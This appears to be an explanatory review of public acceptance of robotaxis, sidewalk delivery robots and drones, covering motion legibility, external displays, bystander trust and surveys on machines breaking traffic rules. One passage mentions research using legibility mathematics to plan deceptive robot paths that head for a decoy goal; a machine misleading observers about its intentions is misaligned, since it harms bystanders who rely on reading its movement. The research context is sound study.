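# Visible rule-following and public acceptance of robotaxis, delivery robots, drones and AI agents

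## Bystanders, acceptance and warranted trust

Robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots and delivery drones work in public around bystanders, people who neither operate them nor chose to use them. Bystanders judge the machines mostly by what they can see in passing, above all whether a machine stops, gives way and follows local rules. Visible rule-following is compliance that a bystander can perceive without special access to the system, and researchers study its effect on public acceptance. The same issue now arises for AI agents, software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as browsing, emailing or buying, on someone's behalf.

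A pedestrian reaches a marked crossing as a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, approaches with nobody inside. The car slows, stops short of the line and waits until the pedestrian reaches the far kerb. Empty cars are common where robotaxis operate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data to report on Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the miles its cars drove in California had no rider aboard.

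The pedestrian who watches a car stop can see the sensors on its roof, but not what they register, the software and its limits, or the remote staff who sometimes help. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), but an ordinary crossing on a clear day is unlikely to be one of them. Remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California that quarter, by Hubbard's figures, which works out at about one every 200 miles. For a few seconds, a car waiting for remote help can look the same from the kerb as a car giving way.

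Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. A pedestrian could look up this crash record but could not learn it by watching the car. The company's conduct, such as what its managers do after a near miss, is even harder to observe. Even the public data have gaps, since trip counts for individual census tracts are redacted.

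### The three machines in late 2026

Robotaxis carry paying passengers on public roads. Waymo's service reached 14 US cities in September 2026, when it began opening to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Driverless taxis run commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Europe is well behind the United States and China. In June, an AFP story in Business Recorder described European trials as about to start, under rules that require a human safety driver. The bystanders are pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and anyone who lives on a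 street where the cars drive or wait.

Sidewalk robots carry groceries and meals over short distances. Starship Technologies, which operates in the United States, Britain and Estonia, uses a knee-high, six-wheeled box that weighs about 35 kg and has a blinking orange flag. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed these robots with cameras and noted that they go faster than walking pace when the way is clear. Coco Robotics, a Californian company that has built more than 1,000 robots, is newer to Britain. Browning (2026), in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, reported that its British service would start in London's Canary Wharf in October 2026, followed by Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees, Nottingham and Trafford. By November the robots were on London's streets, and Musa (2026), in *Coco appoints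 Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*, listed the work people do to keep them running, which includes battery swaps, repairs, cleaning, overnight storage and emergency call-outs. Bystanders are everyone else who needs the pavement, including people with prams, canes or wheelchairs, for whom a badly parked robot is a serious obstacle.

Delivery drones fly light packages to homes, so the bystanders are mostly neighbours under the flight path, who hear the drones whether or not they ever order anything. At the start of September 2026, Amazon's drones flew from 11 sites in 10 US metropolitan areas across Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, Nebraska and Texas (Sleightholm, 2026, *Amazon Plans Major Expansion of Prime Air Drone Delivery in 2026*). Amazon aims to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Walmart, DoorDash and Uber are also expanding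 their drone deliveries (Betz, 2026, *Amazon plans massive expansion of Prime Air drone deliveries*).

### Why a bystander's position differs from a user's

A robotaxi passenger has agreed to the ride, benefits from it and has an app. Someone who orders a delivery by sidewalk robot is in much the same position. Pelikan and colleagues point out that the order is largely a private event on the customer's phone, and people on the street see only a box on wheels going somewhere. If the robot hits a bystander, that person is injured without having accepted the risk or received the delivery.

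Bystanders do benefit if robotaxis crash less often than the human drivers they replace, and pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. But the benefit to each pedestrian is small, and none of them can choose or decline it. People also know a lot about human drivers from driving or from a lifetime of watching them, and can learn something from a driver's glance or wave at a crossing. When the driving seat is empty, they have to rely on the car's movements instead.

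The same person can ride in a robotaxi one day and encounter one as a pedestrian the next. Researchers who study robots in public usually use "bystanders" to mean people physically near the machine, and they call some of them "incidentally copresent" because they just happen to be there. For AI agents, the definition has to include people who are not nearby. Someone who receives an email written by an agent is affected by the agent without having chosen it, and may be far from anything they could observe.

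### Acceptance, trust and warrant

People accept a system when they are willing to let it operate around them. Their acceptance shows in their opinions, their behaviour on the street, whether they complain, and their political support. Trust requires more than acceptance. Its most widely used definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not the one who trusts can monitor or control them.

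That last condition matters at the crossing. A pedestrian who waits for the wheels to stop before stepping off the kerb is monitoring the car, and trusts only that it will not start again. Stepping out while the car is still rolling takes much more trust. The definition also fits bystanders a little awkwardly, because anyone on a street is exposed to the cars on it, whether they choose to be or not. They can choose only how much margin to leave, such as how early to step out or how close to the cars to let a child walk.

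Bystanders often don't consciously choose to trust. Mayer and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, and without considering carrying one, is confident. Trust requires seeing the risk and going ahead anyway. Residents who have stopped noticing robotaxis may have confidence in this sense, which a survey question about trust would not easily detect.

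People can accept a technology without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a coworker they do not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any harm. A resident might likewise put up with sidewalk robots because they believe the city will revoke the operator's permit after the first injury. Bystanders can also accept robots they do not trust because they lack alternatives, which is often the case.

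Opinions among people near a machine tend to be too mixed for a single "for or against" answer to capture well. Virginia Tech researchers collected 821 usable survey responses in Christiansburg, Virginia, where the drone company Wing had been delivering to homes since 2019. *When the Drone Is in Your Backyard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 75% of respondents who named noise as a drawback still felt positive about drone delivery. These respondents had exposure, meaning that they lived near the system, saw it or used it, whereas most survey respondents elsewhere had only heard of drone delivery. The survey did not measure trust, and Wing paid for the mailing and incentives.

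Predictability is also different from trust. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a boss who always punishes people who bring bad news is predictable, but this doesn't make anyone more willing to do so. Similarly, a robot can predictably block the same kerb ramp every morning without earning trust.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and judge it by whether it is calibrated, meaning that its level matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in a system's ability barely changes people's trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function. For example, someone might trust a robotaxi to stop for pedestrians and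 have no view on how it handles a burst water main.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust a system to do some specified thing, which they call a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it, and their test is whether changing the system's real capability would change the trust. An experimenter could in principle measure people's trust, secretly make the system better or worse, measure again, and take the change in trust as the degree to which it was warranted.

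By this test, watching a robotaxi stop at crossings gives pedestrians some warrant for trusting it to stop there, but not for trusting it to be safe in general. If an engineer degraded the software so that the car often failed to stop for people on foot, pedestrians would notice and trust it less. If the engineer degraded only its handling of flooded roads, the car would still stop at dry crossings as before, so a pedestrian who had concluded from those stops that it was safe in general would trust it just as much. How far good conduct in one setting is evidence about another is partly a statistical question, which the section on what observed rule-following can prove discusses.

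Warrant and calibration usually occur together, and Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers treat them as one thing. But trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Someone who trusts a robotaxi because it is clean and looks expensive may, by luck, trust it exactly as much as it merits. The trust does no harm, but it is still unwarranted because it would persist even if the driving got worse. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished software interface. A big budget may pay for both a good interface and a good model, but a user whose trust comes from the interface would not notice if the model got worse.

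The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a strong example of unwarranted trust. Lee and See recount that its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The accident resembled Jacovi and colleagues' experiment, in that the system stopped being trustworthy but the crew relied on it as much as before. A pedestrian has only a few seconds and a view of the outside of the vehicle, which is much less to go on than these professionals had with their instruments.

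Reassurance is the feeling of safety that comes from cues that would look the same whether or not the system was safe, such as fresh paint or a friendly face on a delivery robot. A car stopping at a crossing gives some evidence of safety, because an unsafe car might well fail to stop. But the evidence is limited, because many kinds of unsafe car would stop every time.

### Which rules, and which risks people can see

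"Keeping the rules" can mean following formal rules or informal norms. Formal rules are written requirements, such as a speed limit or the duty to stop for a school bus. Informal norms are unwritten expectations about conduct. On a road with a 30 mph limit where everyone drives at 40, a robotaxi that holds 30 follows the formal rule but breaks the norm of keeping up with traffic. A parent on the pavement may admire this, while the driver stuck behind the robotaxi may think it is broken, or overtake in an unsafe place. Programming the robotaxi to do 40 would please the driver, but it would then be breaking the law in public view.

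Social norms govern almost all behavior on sidewalks. Pelikan and colleagues draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "civil inattention", the habit of registering strangers without staring at them, and on studies of how people adjust their paths to one another as they overtake. A robot can repeatedly violate these norms without committing an offence. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complained that delivery robots too often fail to grasp the rules of the road or the sidewalk.

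A robotaxi may cross a solid line to get round a stopped lorry, or pull over early to let an ambulance by. These are discretionary actions, unusual manoeuvres chosen for safety or traffic flow, and they may be legal or illegal. Onlookers have to work out the reason from the movement alone, so their understanding depends largely on legibility, which is how early and correctly they can infer a machine's intention from its behaviour.

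People also judge a risk they cannot observe differently from one they can, even when the expected harm is the same. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people's views of very different hazards vary along two dimensions, which a course page for Sacramento State's *Honors 101* sets out in a table. The first is how unknown the hazard is: whether people can observe it, whether those exposed know about it, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, whether the risk is new, and whether science understands it. Genetically engineered food is at the unknown end and bees are at the known end. The second dimension is dread, which covers fatal or catastrophic consequences, unfair distribution and involuntary exposure. Nuclear power scores high on dread and X-rays score low.

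A robotaxi is in plain view and a collision hurts immediately, as with bees, but its software is new and opaque to the people around it, as with engineered food. Visible rule-following can make the risk more familiar by letting passers-by observe some of it. It does not change involuntary exposure, which is part of dread, and in Slovic's data dread tracked perceived risk more closely than unfamiliarity did. A resident who objects to being part of someone else's experiment could still object after watching the car stop courteously many times.

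This raises two questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether seeing these machines follow rules makes bystanders more willing to have them operate nearby. The second is whether it should, or whether their trust would stay just as high if the machines became less safe in ways bystanders couldn't notice.

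## How machines show what they are about to do

Pedestrians have to work out what a driverless car is about to do from its movement and any lights, sounds and labels its maker has added. Roboticists have a mathematical account of how movement reveals intention. They developed it with robot arms reaching for objects on a table, but it applies to anything that moves towards a goal while people watch.

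### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that predictability and legibility can conflict. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and with confidence. Engineers have tended to assume that predictable motion will also be legible.

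A longer treatment by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path $\xi$ has a cost $C[\xi]$, such as its length, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi)=\exp(-C[\xi])$$

For legibility, the observer has seen the robot go from its start $S$ to its current position $Q$, and applies Bayes' rule to each goal $G$ it might have:

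$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\;\propto\; P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and the other factor is how likely the movement so far would be if $G$ were the goal. In practice, researchers estimate that factor by comparing two routes to $G$, one that includes the movement so far and the cheapest one from the start (a star marks a cheapest path):

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-C[\xi^*_{Q\to G}]\right)}{\exp\left(-C[\xi^*_{S\to G}]\right)}$$

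In other words, a goal becomes less plausible the bigger the detour the robot would have made if it were going there. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, which lasts for a time $T$, and gives early moments more weight:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

This score is still in use. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies it with path length as the cost.

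Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a square to one of two doors. Both are 12 metres ahead, one 5 metres to the left and the other 5 metres to the right, so each is 13 metres away in a straight line. The robot is going to the right-hand door, but a person watching it thinks at first that both doors are equally likely. The table compares two ways of covering the first 2.6 metres.

| First 2.6 m | Shortest total route to the right-hand door | Shortest total route to the left-hand door | Probability of the right-hand door |
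|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right-hand door | 13.00 m | 13.92 m | 72% |
| Swinging out to the right (2.4 m sideways, 1 m forward) | 13.90 m | 15.86 m | 88% |

On the straight path, a robot heading for the left-hand door would have made a detour of 0.92 metres. The two doors therefore get weights of 1 and exp(−0.92), or 0.40, and the right-hand door's share is 1/1.40. Swinging out makes the robot's goal clearer sooner, but the robot travels 0.9 metres further and its path is 0.41 times as predictable. The percentages depend on how strongly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently, which researchers have to estimate or assume.

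In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested exaggerated robot paths on people new to robots. Moderate exaggeration made the robot's goal easier to recognize, but beyond a certain limit the path confused people, and they became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reported that predictable and legible motion increased people's trust and comfort when they worked alongside a robot. But it also extended the mathematics to deception, which *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses to plan paths that head for a decoy before curving towards the true goal. The first part of such a path would seem clear to an observer, but would lead them to infer the wrong goal.

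For a car at a crossing, the two goals are stopping before the line and driving through. The car stays in its lane in both cases, so a pedestrian has to tell them apart mainly by speed. Braking earlier than necessary, the equivalent of swinging out, makes it clearer that the car will stop. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, reviewed driving software designed to interact with people and found that its developers rarely assessed it from the point of view of the human drivers around it. In one of the most thorough evaluations they found, 24 people each encountered the software three times.

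### Speed, stopping distance and position

Much of the evidence on how pedestrians read driverless cars comes from studies that used human drivers. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat and sent the car past people on Stanford's campus. They filmed 67 encounters, 49 at a crossing outside a car park and 18 at a traffic circle, and interviewed 30 of the people. The car had no display. The hidden driver was cautious on the first day. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved off again just as the person was about to cross.

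Most people walked in front of the car as they would with any other. Only two clearly avoided it, both on the second day, and they looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. The researchers concluded that most pedestrians may not need special signals, but warned that people on a Silicon Valley campus may be unusually aware of automation. Li, Currano and colleagues later used the method with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that it worked there too (*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*).

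Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in Nottingham, reported in *On face value*. They filmed 520 pedestrians around a hidden-driver car, with and without displays, and surveyed 64. Asked what mattered most in deciding whether to cross, 25 of the 62 who answered named the car's speed and 18 its distance from the crossing. Ten named the display, seven the car's position in the road and two the behaviour of other people.

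Early braking gives a pedestrian more time to see that the car is slowing. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment at Leeds in which a virtual car approached at 30 mph and started braking either 43 or 33 metres away. At the braking rates given in the paper, the car slowed for about six seconds from 43 metres and four and a half from 33. The pedestrian still cannot tell whether the car is braking for them, for someone else or for an obstacle further on.

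One car's braking can also lead people to step in front of another. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of automated truck platoons, summarises a virtual-reality trial in which 60 people crossed a two-lane road. They tended to accept shorter gaps in traffic when an automated car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were still approaching in the far one.

When a car stops well short of the line, anyone can see the gap. But a stopped car can start again, and this confused people at Stanford. One described waiting to see what the car would do, starting to cross, and stopping when it seemed about to move. The Leeds car sped up again without stopping if the participant had already crossed. This is sensible, but it could surprise a second pedestrian following a few steps behind.

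A car's position in the lane can indicate that it is about to turn, pull in or pass something. This cue is the most like the robot's swing in the example above, and it is often ambiguous. Someone waiting to cross would want to know whether a car drifting towards the kerb is about to pick up a passenger or is making room for an oncoming lorry.

### Lights and displays

Many designers have proposed replacing the driver's nod or wave with an external display. Some displays describe what the car is doing, with words such as "Braking", and others instruct the pedestrian, with words such as "Walk". Large and colleagues note that most researchers prefer the first kind, which is closer to British guidance that drivers should not wave people across.

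In a Nottingham study, a car had three displays, which a researcher in the back seat switched as the car began to brake. One showed a face that looked around and smiled, with a speech bubble saying the car was giving way. Another showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The third was a strip of light that moved and blinked like an eye. Of the people who answered about each display, 15 of 23 found the face clear and 14 of 23 found the car picture clear, while 15 of 18 found the light strip unclear. Twelve of 23 trusted the face, 16 of 23 the car picture and 5 of 18 the strip.

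The displays had less effect on what people did. Of 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 noticed the display before deciding and 10 said it influenced them. Almost everyone who was filmed crossed in front of the car, whichever display it had and even when it had none. When the car showed the face, people took an average of 8.5 seconds to cross, compared with 7.6 when it had no display, and looked at the car for 2.9 seconds rather than 1.9. Large and colleagues attributed this to curiosity, which would probably wear off. Until it does, pedestrians spend more time in the road and may be watching other traffic less.

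The hidden driver in Nottingham gave way to everyone, so the displays were never wrong. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested the effect of a misleading display. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator they could walk around in. They had read that a pulsing band of light meant the car was giving way. The light came on in 18 of the first 36 crossings, and the car gave way each time. On the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 mph, leaving less than three seconds before it reached the pedestrian.

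Thirty-five per cent of the participants walked into the road, some far enough for the virtual car to hit them. This figure excludes seven people who had often walked in front of cars that were not stopping. The remaining participants had almost never been in the road when a car without a light drove through, so the light very probably led them to step out. Average trust then fell to about 2 out of 10, but recovered almost at once when the light worked again.

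The light failed again on the last crossing. This time, none of the people used to seeing it come on before the car braked were in the road when the car passed, but some of those used to a later light still were. The researchers suspect that the first group had learned to wait until the car was actually slowing.

This comes close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust. About a third of the participants did not adjust their trust in time, because they were following the light more than the car. We probably can't infer from the experiment how often this would happen on a street. The participants were young, knew that no real car could hit them, and had instructions that ordinary pedestrians would not have. But even a working display could mislead someone on a real street, because the car might be signalling to another pedestrian.

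This gets worse when several cars have displays. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed a virtual four-lane road with no traffic lights. They misjudged when to cross mainly because of signals from cars giving way in a lane other than the one they had to deal with. Instructions such as "Walk" caused more of these mistakes than messages about the car. But messages about the car took more mental effort and were more distracting, so neither kind was clearly better. Most participants worked or studied in transport, and people without that background might do worse.

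Displays can also change how people treat cars that lack them. *Wait or cross?* describes another virtual-reality trial, in which 51 people crossed earlier and felt safer when automated cars had displays. When only some of the cars had them, people became more cautious around the others. A car without a display may still be giving way, though the caution would be reasonable if every car that gives way lit up.

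Braking is a more reliable signal than any of these displays, because a light can indicate that a car is yielding when the car is not slowing down. A display is therefore safest when it accompanies braking that the pedestrian can already see, although it then adds less information.

### Sound and markings

Sound can reach someone who is looking at a phone or cannot see the car, but it is harder to tell which of several cars is making it or whom it is for. These experiments provide little evidence on sound. The Leeds simulator was silent, and the Nottingham displays were only visual and in English, which Large and colleagues accept made them less accessible. When they asked what a future driverless car should communicate, 5 of 35 answers mentioned a sound, compared with 9 for a gesture or hand signal.

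Markings and the identification signals that drones broadcast identify a machine or its operator and help people report it afterwards. Markings don't show what the machine is about to do, and they can be false. The Stanford car had prop sensors and stickers that labelled it autonomous, and 26 of the 30 people interviewed believed it was driving itself. The Nottingham researchers added nothing to suggest that the car was driverless, but 33 of 64 respondents still thought it was, and another 20 were unsure.

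### Friendly faces

People can like a machine without being able to tell what it is about to do. *To Smile or Not to Smile?*, by Schneider, Billah and Fitter, compared two sidewalk delivery robots in an online survey of 100 people. Half saw one robot and half saw the other, in a photograph and three short videos. One was Starship's plain white box, and the other was Dax, which has a head on a jointed neck and animated eyes that can turn into hearts. Dax looked at the person filming as it passed, and shook its head at someone who got in its way.

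People rated Dax, which has eyes, as warmer and more competent, though the robots did not differ significantly on discomfort. Those who saw Dax were also more likely to say that it could not harm anyone unless programmed to, and that it could not injure small children or pets. None of the videos included a crash record or a brake test. More people said they would help Dax after it had bumped into them and slightly hurt them.

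The friendly features may not fully explain the ratings. The robots also differed in size and shape, and when a person blocked the way, the Starship robot swerved and sped up to get past, which viewers could reasonably have taken as a sign that it was more dangerous. The survey measured warmth and competence, not trust, and viewers did not have to step in front of either robot. It suggests that a friendly design can make a robot seem more capable and less harmful, but it cannot show how much of this effect comes from the face.

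Some respondents thought Dax could manipulate people socially, but none of the 50 who saw the Starship robot thought the same of it. People who saw Dax also cared more about having their data deleted, perhaps because the camera in its head was obvious.

Heart-shaped eyes offer only reassurance. The smile on the Nottingham car did convey information, because it appeared only when the car was giving way. But the picture of a car conveyed the same information, and people found it about as clear as the smile and trusted it at least as much. People rated the face slightly more likeable, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

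### An intention and the rule behind it

A car can make it clear that it is going to stop without revealing why. It might stop because its software always gives way at marked crossings, because it predicted a collision, or because a remote worker intervened. A pedestrian who sees the car stop cannot tell which of these reasons applies. The legibility formula has the same limit, as it ranks possible goals and leaves out the reasons for them.

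The reason a car stops for one pedestrian matters to the next. Software that always gives way at crossings would wait for someone standing still at the kerb, but software that only avoids collisions might drive on. Rothenbücher and colleagues argued that people will not need to stare at a driverless car to make it obey the rules, because it follows set algorithms. They added that these algorithms vary in reliability and that outsiders do not always know their settings. A car that follows a bad algorithm exactly can also break a traffic rule.

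Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and also meeting other road users' expectations, including formal and informal rules. A delivery robot that always cuts in front of people, and signals well in advance that it will, would be predictable and legible but would still break an informal rule against cutting in.

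A bystander gets better evidence that a machine is following a rule when little else would explain its behaviour. If a car waits at a red light with no other traffic and nobody crossing, it is probably not reacting to a hazard. Someone watching could reasonably conclude that it stops for red lights, but would still not know whether it gives way to a person waiting at an unlit crossing.

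## How people judge machines that keep or break rules

People do not always want a machine to keep every rule. Many drivers exceed the speed limit when everyone around them does, and many would cross a painted line to let an ambulance through. To find out whether people hold machines to a stricter standard, researchers have asked the public which rules should apply to machines. They have also described the same manoeuvre to different groups, telling some that a human was driving and others that a computer was.

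### The rules people want machines to follow

Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021 for *Driverless Futures?*. In early 2022, Tennant and colleagues asked 1,890 people in the United States nearly the same questions. Of these respondents, 992 in Britain and 485 in the United States answered the most detailed questions about rules.

| Statement | Agreed, Britain | Agreed, US |
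|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles must follow the same rules as other road users | 86% | 86% |
| Self-driving vehicles may break formal rules in some situations | 17% | 28% |
| Human drivers sometimes need to break the rules | 42% | 47% |
| Drivers sometimes have to use common sense instead of just following the official handbook | 77% | 79% |
| Self-driving vehicles may drive less well because they lack human common sense | 60% | 53% |

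In Britain, more than twice as many survey respondents accepted rule-breaking by human drivers as by self-driving vehicles. Part of this gap may come from the wording. The statement about humans was about whether they sometimes need to break rules, while the one about self-driving vehicles was about whether they should be allowed to. Someone can believe that drivers occasionally have to break a rule without thinking it should be allowed. Neither statement named a situation, so people who pictured speeding might have answered differently if they had pictured making way for an ambulance.

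Most respondents also wanted self-driving vehicles to drive more cautiously than people do (77% in Britain and 84% in the United States). Perhaps they wanted strict obedience because they doubted the machines' judgement. If so, the preference could weaken as the machines improve. A separate group of 80 experts, recruited through the researchers' contacts and online forums, tended to favour more flexibility. Few members of the public had any experience of self-driving vehicles. Even among 152 people in the Phoenix area, where driverless cars were already running, just over half had not seen the service or did not know about it, and three had used it.

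When a rule protects pedestrians, people seem to apply it equally to humans and machines. Another 1,010 British respondents considered three scenes at a zebra crossing: an adult looking at a phone, an elderly person who seemed to be letting the car go first, and schoolchildren chatting at the kerb. On average 86% wanted the vehicle to stop, with little difference between human and machine drivers.

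People also apply road rules in places that have none. For *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2021), Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a driverless golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. About half imagined walking near the cart, and the rest imagined riding in it. In a corridor where everyone was walking the same way, those who imagined walking preferred the cart to keep left. The most common reason (given 37 times) was the road rule that faster vehicles overtake on the left. When the scene had only one pedestrian, they had no clear preference. Both groups thought the cart was safer when it moved with the crowd than when it asked people to make way, and safer when it stopped for a child than when it steered around one.

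Passengers mostly thought the cart should wait when it got stuck behind someone, but pedestrians mostly said they would step aside, often because a cart behind them would make them anxious or might hit them. An operator who saw them move could easily mistake this for acceptance, or even politeness. The survey had no human-driven cart for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would be less anxious with a driver on board.

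### When the law is inconvenient

People who want machines to obey the law can feel differently when that obedience delays them. Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (*Law and Order*, 2024) showed 49 German drivers three simulated clips, seen from inside a driverless car that obeyed the law to its passenger's disadvantage. In one, the car passed a friend waiting in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on. In another, it kept to a 60 km/h limit while other cars overtook. In the third, it kept the legal distance from the car in front, and other drivers pushed into the gap.

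| Scene | Would break the rule themselves | Wanted the car to break it |
|---|---|---|
| No-stopping zone | 35 of 49 | 16 of 49 |
| Speed limit | 31 of 49 | 9 of 49 |
| Following distance | 29 of 49 | 9 of 49 |

Most of these drivers would have broken the law themselves, but far fewer wanted the car to do it for them. In every scene, at least half said they would take control, rising to about three-quarters in the no-stopping zone. Stampf and colleagues suggest that people want to keep the responsibility for breaking a rule. Some may also have given the answer they thought respectable.

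In a second study, 30 people aged 18 to 34 had to pick up a man from a no-stopping zone in virtual reality. A legal car park was in sight, but using it meant waiting about a minute. When participants drove themselves, they stopped illegally in 52 of 60 runs. When the car drove and asked whether it should stop there anyway, they had it stop in 46 of 60. When it offered to let them drive, they stopped illegally in 41 of 60. A version that refused requests to stop there always went on to the car park.

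People reported much more conflict with the car in all these automated versions (3.2 to 3.3 out of 5) than when they drove unaided (1.8). They reported just as much when they were driving and the car only warned them about the zone, so the conflict seems to have come from the reminder of the law, regardless of who was in control. Stampf and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the car that rejected illegal requests and the cars that gave in.

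These people were users, and bystanders have different interests. Germany bans stopping on some roads partly because a stationary car can cause a crash behind it. A driverless car that stops there whenever its passenger confirms the request puts cyclists behind it at risk to save the passenger a minute.

A driver stuck behind a law-abiding car is closer to a bystander. For *Public expectations of the judgment of artificial intelligence*, Tanibe surveyed 221 Japanese drivers online in January 2023. They imagined being behind a car doing 50 km/h, the speed limit, on a road where most cars were doing 60 to 65. The next lane was too full to move into, and other cars were queuing up behind. Half the scenarios, assigned at random, described the car in front as fully self-driving. The other half did not mention its driver, because Tanibe assumed people would picture a human.

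In Tanibe's study, self-driving and ordinary cars got similar ratings on both a positive scale (how reassuring and trustworthy the car was) and a negative one (how annoying and inflexible it was). The two groups of participants also did not differ in how far they thought cars should go with the flow of traffic. These results did not support Tanibe's hypothesis that people would want self-driving cars to keep to the speed limit more than they wanted human drivers to.

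Tanibe then compared respondents by how they drove. Among those who usually matched the traffic around them, the law-abiding self-driving car scored 3.95 out of 7 on the positive scale and the ordinary car 3.47. Among those who usually kept to the limit, the scores were almost the same (4.86 and 4.90). People who speed with the traffic may therefore be a little more lenient towards a self-driving car that keeps to the limit than towards an ordinary car that does.

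This is weak evidence, because Tanibe had not predicted the pattern and found it on only one of the three measures. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three measures. The scores are also estimates from a fitted line, not averages of two groups of people. At most, drivers who follow the flow of traffic found the slow machine more reassuring than the slow human, but they disliked it just as much.

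The main prediction may have failed because some respondents judged the person in the self-driving car, assuming that person had chosen its speed. The unwritten norm of keeping up with speeding traffic may also be weaker than drivers' behavior suggests. More than half the respondents said they met speeding traffic almost every time they drove, but their average support for going along with it was near the middle of the scale. Tanibe suggests that many drivers may dislike speeding and do it because they think everyone else approves. If so, a robotaxi that kept to the limit would offend fewer people than the speed of traffic suggests.

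### Blame for crossing the line, and for staying behind it

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on rule-breaking, from three online experiments with people living in Britain. Each participant read nine illustrated stories about a vehicle in difficulty. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road, the vehicle swerves over the centre line, and another car backs out of a driveway into its path. Some participants were told that a professional driver was in control, and others that a fully autonomous system was, both with "an impeccable safety record". The stories ended either in a collision with minor injuries or in a near miss.

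In the legal version, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which British drivers may do when it is safe. In the illegal version, it crossed double solid lines. In a third version, it obeyed the law by braking or waiting behind the solid lines, and the outcome was good or bad. Readers rated blame and trust from 0 to 10.

| | Crossed broken line (legal) | Crossed solid lines (illegal) | Stayed in lane |
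|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 152 | 171 |
| Blame after the worse outcome | 3.92 | 5.49 | 3.54 |
| Blame after the better outcome | 2.15 | 2.90 | 1.52 |
| Effect of outcome on blame (η²) | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Effect of human or machine on blame (η²) | not significant | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Trust in the human driver | 7.29 | 6.17 | 7.40 |
| Trust in the autonomous system | 5.17 | 3.94 | 5.60 |
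| Effect of human or machine on trust (η²) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The η² values show roughly what share of the variation in ratings each factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The outcome affected blame far more than whether the driver was a human or an autonomous system. In the illegal version, a collision drew 2.6 points more blame than a near miss. The autonomous system received 0.7 points more blame than the human (4.54 against 3.86).

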